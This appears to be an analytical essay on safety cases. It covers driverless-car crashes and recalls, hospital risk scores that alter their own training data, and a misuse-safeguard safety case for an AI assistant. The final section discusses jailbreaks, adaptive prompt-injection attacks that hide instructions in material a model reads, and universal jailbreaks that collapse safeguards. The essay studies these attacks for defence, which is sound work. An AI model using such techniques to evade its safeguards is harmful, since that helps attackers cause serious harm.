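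The Board found that three failings at Uber contributed: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It traced all three to a poor safety culture, and it also faulted the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera that alerts the operator and a supervisor if the operator looks away for several seconds. With the camera, the safety case can use measurements of the operator's attention instead of assuming it.

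### After the collision in San Francisco

A domain is only as good as the safe state at its edge, and that state has conditions of its own. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the timing from two reports that Cruise had commissioned. Counting from the taxi's first contact with the pedestrian:

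- **1.78 seconds:** the taxi comes to a stop.
- **1.83 seconds:** it starts to move again, to pull out of traffic.
- **3.8 seconds:** a front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion.
- **Within 5 seconds:** remote staff connect and see the taxi already pulling over.
- **8.8 seconds:** it comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The car might have continued for as much as 100 feet if wheel slip had not caused the software to stop it. The software had not registered that anybody was there.

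According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software pulled over or stayed still depending on the type of collision, and it had misclassified this one as a side impact. Pulling over was meant to bring the car to what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite the name, the standard requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A car stopped at the kerb may well be at less risk of a second collision, but the manoeuvre that takes it there can still kill someone.

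The analysis omitted the condition that nobody is under the car when it moves. This is nearly always true in ordinary driving, but if the car hits a pedestrian, the collision may well make it false. Millions of uneventful pullovers would therefore give little evidence about whether pulling over after a collision is safe.

As a conservative bound, the software could have assumed, after hitting any object it could not identify, that a person was trapped until a human confirmed otherwise. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote staff, who in this case connected within seconds. But a stationary car can block an ambulance. Koopman suggests that public criticism of earlier Cruise cars that had blocked streets could have pushed the designers towards moving promptly. If he is right, the cars' cautious stops created political pressure that led the company to make them less cautious. He offers no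 direct evidence that this was the motive.

Cruise took more than three weeks to work out how often the problem could recur. It paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, two days after California suspended its permits, and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

### School buses and closed lanes

Waymo's recent recalls show that automated cars can fail repeatedly inside their operating domain. In Austin, the school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that cars which had stopped or were stopping for a bus would move off before it had withdrawn its stop arm or turned off its flashing lights. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by November 2025. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*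 (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles a year later because most of the violations had come after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars failed to recognise the zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after a series of such incidents, and the company stopped using freeways across the country while it worked on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

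These problems arose on streets and freeways that Waymo had chosen to serve, so in practice they were inside its domain. A specification can exclude closed lanes, but a car that fails to recognise a closed lane cannot follow that rule. Waymo responded by withdrawing from freeways altogether, a limit its software can enforce from a map. No comparable limit exists for school buses, because they use the same streets as other traffic.

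These accounts contain no evidence that other road users had adapted to the cars. Waymo's filings describe errors in how its cars responded, and these would have occurred even if the bus drivers and road crews had been used to driverless taxis. Road users may still adapt later. Pedestrians who learn that a driverless car always yields could start stepping out in front of it, and drivers could start cutting in.

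### The five tests applied

The table applies the five tests for fixed conditions to these cases.

| Condition | Control | Independence | Slowness | Range | Watching | May it stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's car is on a mapped route | Pass | Pass | Mostly, until the road changes | Not needed | Pass | Yes |
| Uber's car is not in heavy rain | Fail: policy only | Pass | Fail | "Heavy" needs a number | Relied on the operator | No |
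| Waymo's road has no impassable water | Partial: the company can withdraw cars | Pass | Fail | Pass if the car stops for all doubtful water | Fail: it saw the water and drove on | Only once stopping works |
| Waymo's freeway lane is open | Pass only by leaving freeways | Pass | Fail | No useful bound | Fail: it can miss a closure | No |
| Uber's operator is attentive | Fail: policy only | Fail | Fail | Pass if the case assumes no intervention | Fail: few checks | No |
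| Nobody is under Cruise's car after a collision | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass if the car assumes somebody is | Fail: it moved before staff connected | No |
| People treat driverless cars like any others | Fail | Fail | Unknown | No agreed bound | Partial, through crash data | No |

Rain and lane closures occur whether or not a driverless car is present, so a developer can hope to keep them outside the operating domain by measuring conditions better and stopping sooner. The last three conditions depend on what the car does, so the problem arises wherever it drives. If Uber had moved its tests to an emptier road in perfect weather, its operators might have paid even less attention.

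### What mileage can and cannot show

The industry has a good answer to the demand for more modelling: data from real driving already include the effects of inattentive pedestrians, impatient drivers behind the automated cars and any habits people have formed around those cars. If road users had adapted in a way that caused many more crashes, the increase would appear in the crash rate even if no model included adaptation.

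Waymo's data put its cars at 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians over 170 million driverless miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) gives an earlier company figure of 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, and notes that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. The recalls don't refute this, because a fleet can have trouble with floods and school buses and still injure far fewer people than human drivers would.

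Mileage is much weaker evidence about rare events. If a hazard occurs at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). This falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3, so 170 million miles without an event would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one in 57 million miles. The rarer end of Cruise's estimate was one in 100 million miles. A hazard that rare would have an 18 per cent chance of not occurring in Waymo's whole record. Yet a fleet driving 2 million miles a week, as Waymo's was in 2025, would encounter it about once a year on average.

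The calculation also assumes that all the miles are alike, but Waymo has changed its software and entered new cities. It had been operating in San Antonio for about two months when the flood swept away its car, so most of its record came from elsewhere. A large local change can also have little effect on the average. If a new city accounts for 5 per cent of the miles and people there adapt in a way that doubles the crash rate there, the overall rate rises by only 5 per cent.

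Crash statistics also leave out failures that hurt nobody. A car that illegally passes a school bus while a child is crossing adds nothing to the injury rate if it misses the child. NPR reports that NHTSA inferred from Waymo's more than 100 million miles of driving that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely. Finding them requires counting illegal passes as well as injuries. The count of illegal passes is an example of what engineers call a safety performance indicator.

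Mileage is more useful as evidence when developers break it down by city, road type, weather and software version. The breakdown would show how few of the miles are relevant to a new condition. Waymo could then use its record as strong evidence for the streets it already serves, but would need separate evidence before adding a freeway or a city with flash floods.

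## A hospital risk score that changes the patients it scores

Hospitals use risk scores to find patients who are about to get worse. The software reads vital signs and laboratory results, estimates the chance of an emergency such as sepsis in the next few hours, and alerts staff when the chance is high. When staff act on the alerts, they change the relationship between a patient's signs and what happens next. A safety case might still hold that relationship fixed, because developers train the score on past patients.

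*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert for dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff respond with fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure stays stable. Anyone who compares predictions with outcomes will then count a false alarm, because the record contains a high-risk prediction followed by no event. Preventing emergencies therefore makes the score look less accurate, unlike a driverless car, whose crash record improves when it prevents a crash.

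### Forty patients who look like errors

Suppose 100 patients would all deteriorate without treatment. The score flags all of them, staff treat them, and treatment prevents deterioration in 40. The records show 100 alerts and 60 deteriorations, so the score appears wrong about 40 patients, even though it correctly predicted what would have happened to them without treatment.

If the score also flagged 100 patients who were never in danger, half of its 200 alerts were justified, but only 60 of the 200, or 30 per cent, preceded an event. The records can't be used to tell the 40 patients whom treatment saved from the 100 who would have been fine anyway, because all 140 had an alert, received treatment and stayed stable.

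Suppose instead that there are no extra patients and the hospital retrains the model on the new records. The retrained model estimates a 60 per cent risk for patients like the original 100. If the hospital's alert threshold is 50 per cent, staff keep treating these patients and 60 still deteriorate, as predicted. If the threshold is 70 per cent, the model flags none of them, so staff don't treat them and all 100 deteriorate. The next retraining returns the estimate to 100 per cent, and the hospital then alternates between saving 40 patients and saving none each time it retrains.

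Even with the lower threshold, the score is now the risk for patients who will receive treatment. A doctor who mistakes it for a patient's risk without treatment will underestimate that risk by 40 percentage points.

### The mathematics of performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of predictions that change what they predict. Machine learning normally assumes a fixed data distribution, D. The paper replaces D with D(θ), a distribution that depends on the model's parameters θ, the numbers set during training. In a hospital, D(θ) is the distribution of patients' signs and outcomes that results when staff act on the scores from a model with parameters θ.

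Write ℓ(z; θ) for the loss, a measure of how wrong model θ is about patient z. The performative risk is then

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over patients z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it fits the data from its own deployment at least as well as any other model would, so that retraining on those data returns the same model.

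The 100 patients show how the two can differ. Suppose staff now treat in proportion to the estimated risk s, so that the share who deteriorate is 1 − 0.4s. At an estimate of 100 per cent, treatment still saves 40 patients. If the hospital retrains the model every year, the estimates run 100, 60, 76, 70 and 72 per cent, and settle at about 71. This is the stable point, because about 71 of the 100 patients then deteriorate. If the hospital had kept the first model, whose estimates were 40 points too high, 60 would have deteriorated. Retraining makes the score accurate, but about 11 more patients in every 100 deteriorate.

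If the loss is the squared error, the performatively optimal model estimates 67 per cent, and 73 patients deteriorate. Its estimate is nearly 7 points too low, but outcomes are slightly easier to predict when more of them are the same, and this reduces the error by more than the bias adds. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, and in this example the optimal model is worse for patients than the stable one.

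Perdomo and colleagues show the same divergence with a coin whose bias shifts with the forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that, in a more extreme example, retraining converges to the stable model even though it has the highest performative risk of any model.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The symbols mean:

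- **ε, the sensitivity:** the most that the data distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if it were a pile of soil.
- **β, the smoothness of the loss:** an upper limit on how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change.
- **γ, the strong convexity of the loss:** a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards away from its minimum.

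A shift in the data can move the best parameters further when β is large and γ is small. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which corresponds to g in the earlier feedback formula. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the ratio in the hospital example is ε, or 0.4. The estimate starts 29 points from the stable value and is 11, 5 and 2 points away after the first three retrainings.

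The alert with a 70 per cent threshold fails the condition. An estimate of 69 per cent leads to 100 events, and an estimate of 71 per cent leads to 60. Moving the two estimates closer together doesn't shrink that gap while they stay on opposite sides of the threshold, so no finite ε exists. In a real hospital, patients' risks vary, so retraining will move only some patients across the threshold and the overall shift will be less abrupt. The hospital would still have to estimate ε, and it cannot learn how staff will respond to the score from records made before the score was introduced.

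Later work has loosened some of the assumptions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that retraining can converge even without a convex loss if D(θ) meets a different condition. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model will always produce the same data. In a hospital, new drugs and a changing mix of patients break that assumption. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) allows for such outside drift. If at least a share α of the data comes from sources that the model doesn't affect, convergence needs only ε < γ/((1 − α)β). But the stable point now moves with the drift, so retraining may never reach it.

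### A simulation on intensive-care records

In 2023 Akhil Vaid and colleagues, based at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, estimated how much damage this could do. They used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai and at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023). Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days after admission. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three scenarios:

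| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | The model loses 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a kidney-injury model, then builds a mortality model | The mortality model loses 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 per cent |

Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom the model correctly does not flag. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the model flags. *No Universally Effective Model-Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (Gotkine, 2023) reports that the researchers measured the first loss with sensitivity held at 90 per cent. For example, a model with a specificity of 80 per cent would raise 200 false alarms among 1,000 patients who survive. If it lost a quarter of that specificity, it would raise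 400.

The second scenario matters when drawing a system boundary. The team that builds the mortality model may never have worked on the kidney model, but the mortality model's training records already contain the effects of the kidney alerts. A safety case that covers one model at a time would miss this. The researchers called the result a "model-eat-model world", as quoted in the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*

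The interventions were simulated, so the size of each loss depends on the researchers' assumptions about how clinicians would respond and how well treatment would work. The researchers recommended that developers simulate their updating strategy at every site and that hospitals record when a prediction influences a decision.

Retraining worked better in a more recent simulation. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tracked a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit, over the years 2018 to 2023. The model's average AUC, a measure of how well it ranked patients, was 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.875 without it. The result probably differs from Vaid's because the simulation replayed past records, so the model's predictions could not change who was admitted. Retraining only had to keep up with outside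 changes, such as those of the pandemic years.

GPs in Scotland use a score called SPARRA, which estimates a resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the coming year. The public health service recalculates it monthly for almost the whole population. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (2024), Liley, Bohner and colleagues trained version 4 on records of 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018. GPs had access to version 3 throughout that period, so any admission they prevented because of it is missing from the training data.

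Liley and colleagues compared the 50,000 people whom each version ranked highest. About 4,000 more people in version 4's group than in version 3's went on to have an emergency admission. Version 4 may be better at finding people at risk, but version 3's group may also have had fewer admissions because GPs had seen their scores and helped them. The comparison can't separate the two explanations. In practice, patients whom GPs kept out of hospital because of the old score may get a low score from the new one and lose the extra care.

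The service planned to run version 4 without repeated retraining, as it had run version 3 for a decade. This avoids the yearly loop, and a test model trained on 2014 data showed no significant loss of accuracy up to 2017. But version 3 was in use throughout the test, so the test gives little information about what happens when GPs switch from one score to another.

### Accurate and harmful

Vaid and colleagues treated lost accuracy as the harm, but *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's accuracy can rise while patients are harmed.

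The paper's example is a cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. It decides to treat only the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model ranks them lower and the centre stops treating them. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and the centre now treats only patients who don't benefit from it.

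With some invented numbers, for 100 patients of each kind:

| Policy | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: treat everyone | 60 | 50 | 0.55 |
| After: treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 30 | 0.65 |

The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC has gone up even though twenty more patients have died, because those deaths were in the group the model had already ranked lower. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment.

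Whether a rise is good news depends on what the hospital did before and on whom it now treats:

| New policy | Earlier policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high predicted risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
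| Treat patients at high predicted risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

A new sepsis alert that prompts treatment nobody would otherwise have given belongs in the last row, where a falling AUC indicates success, so a hospital that withdrew the alert because its AUC had fallen would lose an effective tool.

The table holds in a deliberately simple setting where the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues still found harmful policies whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. The simulations show that the pattern doesn't need extreme assumptions, but not how many risk scores in use follow it.

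Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction harder to correct. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10 per cent. A model predicts a 9 per cent chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital refuses them ECMO, they die, and the retrained model predicts no chance of survival for the next such patients. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital will not find out, because it never tries the machine on these patients.

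Doctors could make self-fulfilling predictions long before they had software. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients whose doctors predict a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life support. These patients then die even if the prediction was wrong, so the doctors cannot learn from their mistakes.

### What continued accuracy can support

Suppose the only evidence since launch in a safety case for using a score on the wards is that its AUC has stayed above 0.80. This is evidence that the score ranks patients well. Its safety also depends on staff responding to the ranking in a way that helps patients, which the AUC doesn't measure. The usual trigger for a review, a fall in accuracy, has the same flaw. It would have led to a review of the successful sepsis alert and left the radiotherapy policy in place.

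Calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates, is more informative, though van Amsterdam and colleagues prove something awkward about it. If a model was calibrated on the historical data and remains calibrated after deployment, then either treatment didn't change or it changed only where it made no difference. A score that keeps its original calibration has therefore helped nobody. (A retrained score can be calibrated and useful, because the data it now matches include the effect of treatment.)

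The direction of a calibration error can indicate whether a model helped or harmed patients. The radiotherapy model predicted that 50 patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and 30 did, which suggests harm. The sepsis score predicted 100 emergencies and staff saw 60, which suggests benefit. Each gap in effect compares outcomes before and after launch, so it can mislead if something else changed at the same time, such as staffing or the mix of patients. But a developer who recalibrates the model to close the gap removes the only sign of harm or benefit in the accuracy data.

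Accuracy is still worth monitoring to find faults. A broken laboratory feed will also lower the AUC, and a score that ranks patients at random is unlikely to guide treatment well.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to have the model estimate two risks for each patient, one with treatment and one without. In the first example, these would be 60 and 100 per cent. Retraining then no longer counts patients saved by treatment as low-risk. But if staff treat everyone who is flagged, the new records won't show what happens to such patients without treatment. If staff leave some untreated, they usually have a reason, which the data may not include. Sicker patients get more treatment, so if the data don't show how sick they were, the treatment can look harmful.

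*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports that risk models often give the estimated effect of blood-pressure drugs the wrong sign. Researchers can replace that estimate with the effect measured in trials, but the model then predicts less accurately. The paper proposes using one model for a patient's risk at the first visit and another for the effect of any later change in treatment. A hospital that adopts this approach needs good trial evidence for every treatment in the second model.

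A hospital can keep some data free of the score's influence by holding out a group of patients, who receive standard care whatever the model predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this method and its difficulty in medicine. In the example, holding out 5 per cent of patients means that 5 of every 100 patients at risk don't get the treatment an alert would have prompted, and 2 of those 5 deteriorate as a result. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. That leaves less data to learn from, and none if the score has influenced every patient.

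Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial to find out whether a score helps patients. In such a trial, chance decides which caregivers have access to the score. The trial measures patients' outcomes, so it doesn't matter that the score has altered its own data. However, the trial is expensive because it needs many patients. To detect a fall in deteriorations from 10 to 8 per cent with the usual statistical standards, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 3,200 in each group. Randomising whole wards takes more, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. With 200 patients per ward and a modest correlation of 0.01 between their outcomes, the requirement triples to about 9,600 in each group, or 96 wards in total. Balcarcel and colleagues note that a trial can also take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

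Staggered introduction is easier to accept because every ward eventually gets the score and chance decides only the order. During the rollout, the hospital can separate the score's effect from general trends by comparing wards that have it with wards still waiting on the same date. The waiting wards also provide records for retraining that the score hasn't affected. Both benefits end when the last ward gets the score, so the rollout can't show how staff will respond to alerts two years later. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) offers a test that a hospital could repeat at intervals to check whether predictions are changing outcomes. The test can't distinguish a score that is saving lives from one that is causing deaths.

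Regulators have started to agree to changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), calls for a plan with three parts: the manufacturer's intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The agency reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each one. The guidance also covers when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

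A change plan makes the manufacturer think about retraining before launch, but it can also get a bad update rule approved in advance. Suppose a plan lets the manufacturer retrain every six months and release the new model if it predicts the latest records better than the old one. In the first example, the model that estimates 60 per cent would pass easily, and with a 70 per cent threshold, all 100 patients would go untreated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticised the FDA's earlier principles for such plans and a European Medicines Agency paper because both described monitoring that centred on predictive performance.

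A better plan would make release depend on patients' outcomes and state how the manufacturer will handle records of patients whom staff treated after an alert. Hospitals would have to log each alert and the response to it, which takes staff time. The plan would also bind only the manufacturer, so a hospital could still change D(θ) by cutting the team that answers alerts at night, even if θ stayed the same.

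## Misuse safeguards and the number of attackers

AI companies add safeguards to stop people from using their models to cause serious harm. Attackers study these safeguards to beat them and can tell one another what works, whereas doctors and nurses alter a hospital score's data without meaning to. Anyone who writes a safety case for safeguards has to decide how much of the attackers' behaviour to model.

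*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through the decision for a hypothetical developer. Customers reach the developer's assistant over the internet, and without safeguards it would give real help to someone planning large-scale harm. The developer therefore can't argue that the system lacks the capability to help, which is called an inability argument. Instead, the developer claims that the assistant with safeguards adds less expected harm than a set threshold.

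The attackers in this case are novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. The developer relies on expert judgement to support the separate claim that the assistant can't raise risk above the threshold in any other way.

### Paying people to get past the safeguards

The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests and uses classifiers, which are smaller AI models, to screen requests and answers. It checks customers' identities and bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests. It also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. It updates the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours to block the jailbreaks it has found.

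To measure how well the safeguards work, experts first write harmful requests that represent the route to harm. A red team of hired testers and members of the public competing for rewards then tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve that relates time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

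Bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer doesn't enforce them. Instead, it tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty to their scores. A second red team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get past the identity checks. The developer then combines the testers' curves and extrapolates from them.

Clymer and colleagues want the testers to be at least as dangerous as the attackers they represent. Testers earn a bonus for success and own no shares in the company, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. They can ask the assistant anything, start with the easiest requests and use any jailbreak that a novice could find or buy.

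This freedom matters because fixed test sets tend to overstate protection. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that attackers who optimise against a particular defence have repeatedly broken defences that looked robust against a fixed set of attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks that hide instructions in material an AI system reads. On one small model, the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, was about 22 per cent with fixed attacks and 42 per cent with adaptive ones. On a second model, the gap was about 12 percentage points.

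Those figures may exaggerate the gap. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but had the resources to run the adaptive attacks on only 40, which were chosen because they were vulnerable. Still, both papers suggest that adaptive attacks work better than fixed ones, and the red team in the safety case is adaptive by design. The red team's results show how long a capable person needs to get past the safeguards, but not how many people will try.

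### From effort to annual risk

Clymer and colleagues turn the testers' curves into a risk estimate with what they call an uplift model. Uplift is the expected damage with the safeguarded assistant minus the expected damage with no assistant:

U(A_post) = R(A_post) − R(A_none)

The two risks are

R(A_none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

R(A_post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. The symbols mean:

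- A_none, A_pre and A_post: the situations with no assistant, with an assistant that has no safeguards, and with a safeguarded assistant
- a: the expected number of attempts per year
- D: the expected damage from one successful attempt
- f_T(t): the probability density of T, the time that an attacker invests in an attempt
- p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t): the probability that an attempt succeeds after time t in each of the three situations

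Each integral averages the chance of success over the different lengths of time that attackers are prepared to invest.

The published formula for R(A_none) has p_pre where p_none should be. This looks like a misprint, because the paper defines p_none as the success curve with no assistant but never uses it in an equation. As printed, the formula would subtract the risk of the unprotected assistant from the risk of the protected one. Safeguards in this model only slow attackers down, so the difference could never be above zero, and no safeguarded assistant could appear to add risk.

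A fourth equation brings in the red team's results:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In this model, r is the number of harmful requests an attacker has made, Q is the number they would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the total number of days they need to evade the safeguards for those r requests. E(r) is a random variable because some people are quicker than others. An attacker who would have needed r/Q days without safeguards needs E(r) more days with them to reach the same chance of success.

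This example uses invented numbers to show how the parts fit together. Suppose that attackers could make two requests a day without safeguards, and that evading the safeguards adds half a day per request. Sixty requests then take 60 days instead of 30, so the safeguards double the time every attempt needs. Suppose also that half the attackers give up after 60 days and half after 120, that there are 20 attempts a year, and that each successful attempt causes $1 billion of damage.

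| Situation | Success within 60 days | Success within 120 days | Average | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.15% | $30 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.5% | 1% | 0.75% | $150 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 2% | 1.5% | $300 million |

The uplift is $150 million minus $30 million, or $120 million a year. With the formula as printed it would be minus $150 million.

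Each attempt contributes $6 million to the uplift. If the threshold were $200 million, the developer could launch as long as there were no more than 33 attempts a year. The red team cannot determine how many attempts there will be, so Clymer and colleagues leave that estimate to experts in threat modelling. If the experts guessed 20 and the true number was 40, no amount of testing would reveal the error.

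The equations also use the same number of attempts, a, with and without the assistant, which assumes that the assistant prompts no new attempts. If its launch raised the number from 20 to 30, the expected damage with the assistant would be $225 million and the uplift $195 million. This 50 per cent increase in attempts would raise the uplift by more than 60 per cent, because all the expected damage from the extra attempts counts as uplift.

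### The conditions in two lists

The safety case represents changes in three conditions:

- the effort needed to evade the safeguards, which the red team keeps measuring after launch
- a sudden collapse of the safeguards, which the developer simulates
- the developer's response, which has a deadline of one month

It holds four others fixed:

- the number of attempts per year, spread evenly over time
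- the independence of those attempts
- the requests that attackers make, including their order and the number per day
- the rate and spacing of attempts after a jailbreak becomes public

Clymer and colleagues list their assumptions and acknowledge that some "are false", but say that all of them "can be made conservative".

Assuming that attempts are independent has a limited effect on the result, because the threshold applies to expected harm. In the example, 20 attempts a year with a 0.75 per cent chance each give an average of 0.15 successes a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 14 per cent. If they all succeed or fail together, there is a 0.75 per cent chance of 20 successes and otherwise none, but the average is still 0.15. The difference would matter to a regulator who fears a single very large disaster. The average changes only if attackers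 learn from each other, since that raises everyone's chance of success.

The assumption about requests is partly conservative. The developer sets the daily number of requests at the most a novice could benefit from, and testers can choose an easier order for the requests than a real attacker could. But the equations assume that attackers make the same requests with safeguards as without them. Attackers who found some of the information elsewhere would lose less time than the fourth equation predicts.

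The two assumptions about the number of attempts are harder to defend, and the simulation shows why they matter.

### Three months after a collapse

The developer has good reason to plan for a collapse of its safeguards. AISI has found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it has tested. But the effort needed can vary widely. For two models released six months apart, the time AISI's experts needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse differed by a factor of 40. A developer therefore can't assume that the effort measured on an old model applies to a new one, and a high measurement doesn't rule out a later collapse.

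Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the assistant as helpful to attackers as it would be with no safeguards at all. The simulation works as follows:

1. It draws a starting date for each attempt, with every date in the run equally likely.
2. Until the jailbreak appears, each attacker's chance of success follows the curve for the safeguarded assistant.
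3. When the jailbreak appears, attackers keep the progress they have made and continue along the steeper curve for the assistant without safeguards.
4. The simulation adds up the expected successes for each day, converts them to an annual risk, and averages over many runs.

In the example above, an attacker 60 days into an attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, the same as someone who has used an unprotected assistant for 30 days. If the safeguards collapse on that day and the attacker continues for another 60 days, the chance rises to 1.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if the safeguards had stayed intact.

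In the published run, risk starts to climb when the jailbreak appears and eventually levels off. It takes about three months to pass the threshold because attempts take a long time. The developer allows itself one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access, so Clymer and colleagues conclude that the response is fast enough.

The paper describes the one-month figure as arbitrary and the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The three-month figure also comes from example values, so neither number describes a real system. Comparing them is still useful because a developer with better values would have to make the same comparison.

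The response-time rule counts the time to notice a rising risk as well as the time to act on it. In the safety case's main claims, the month starts when the developer identifies the risk, although a footnote includes noticing in the month. If the month starts at identification, the developer has two months to notice the risk. That seems ample for an event as dramatic as a universal jailbreak, but the developer has that long only if the number of attempts stays the same.

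### If three times as many people try

This toy calculation is not from the paper. Suppose the excess risk, meaning the rise in risk since the collapse, grows at a constant rate and reaches the threshold after three months. If the number of attempts is suddenly m times as large, the excess risk grows m times as fast and reaches the threshold after 3/m months.

| Attempts, relative to before the jailbreak | Time until the threshold | Time left to notice, if the response takes one month |
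|---|---|---|
| The same | 3 months | 2 months |
| 1.5 times | 2 months | 1 month |
| 2 times | 1.5 months | About 2 weeks |
| 3 times | 1 month | None |
| 5 times | 18 days | None, and risk is over the threshold for 12 days |

With three times as many attempts, the developer would have to notice the jailbreak on the day it appeared and then use the whole month without any delay.

The calculation is too harsh if the extra attackers start from nothing, because they need time before they can do any damage. Suppose that the newcomers add no risk for their first two weeks. In months, the threshold is then reached at the time t for which

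t/3 + 2(t − 0.5)/3 = 1

which gives t = 1⅓. The developer has about ten days to notice. If newcomers needed three months before they posed any risk, they wouldn't affect the date at all.

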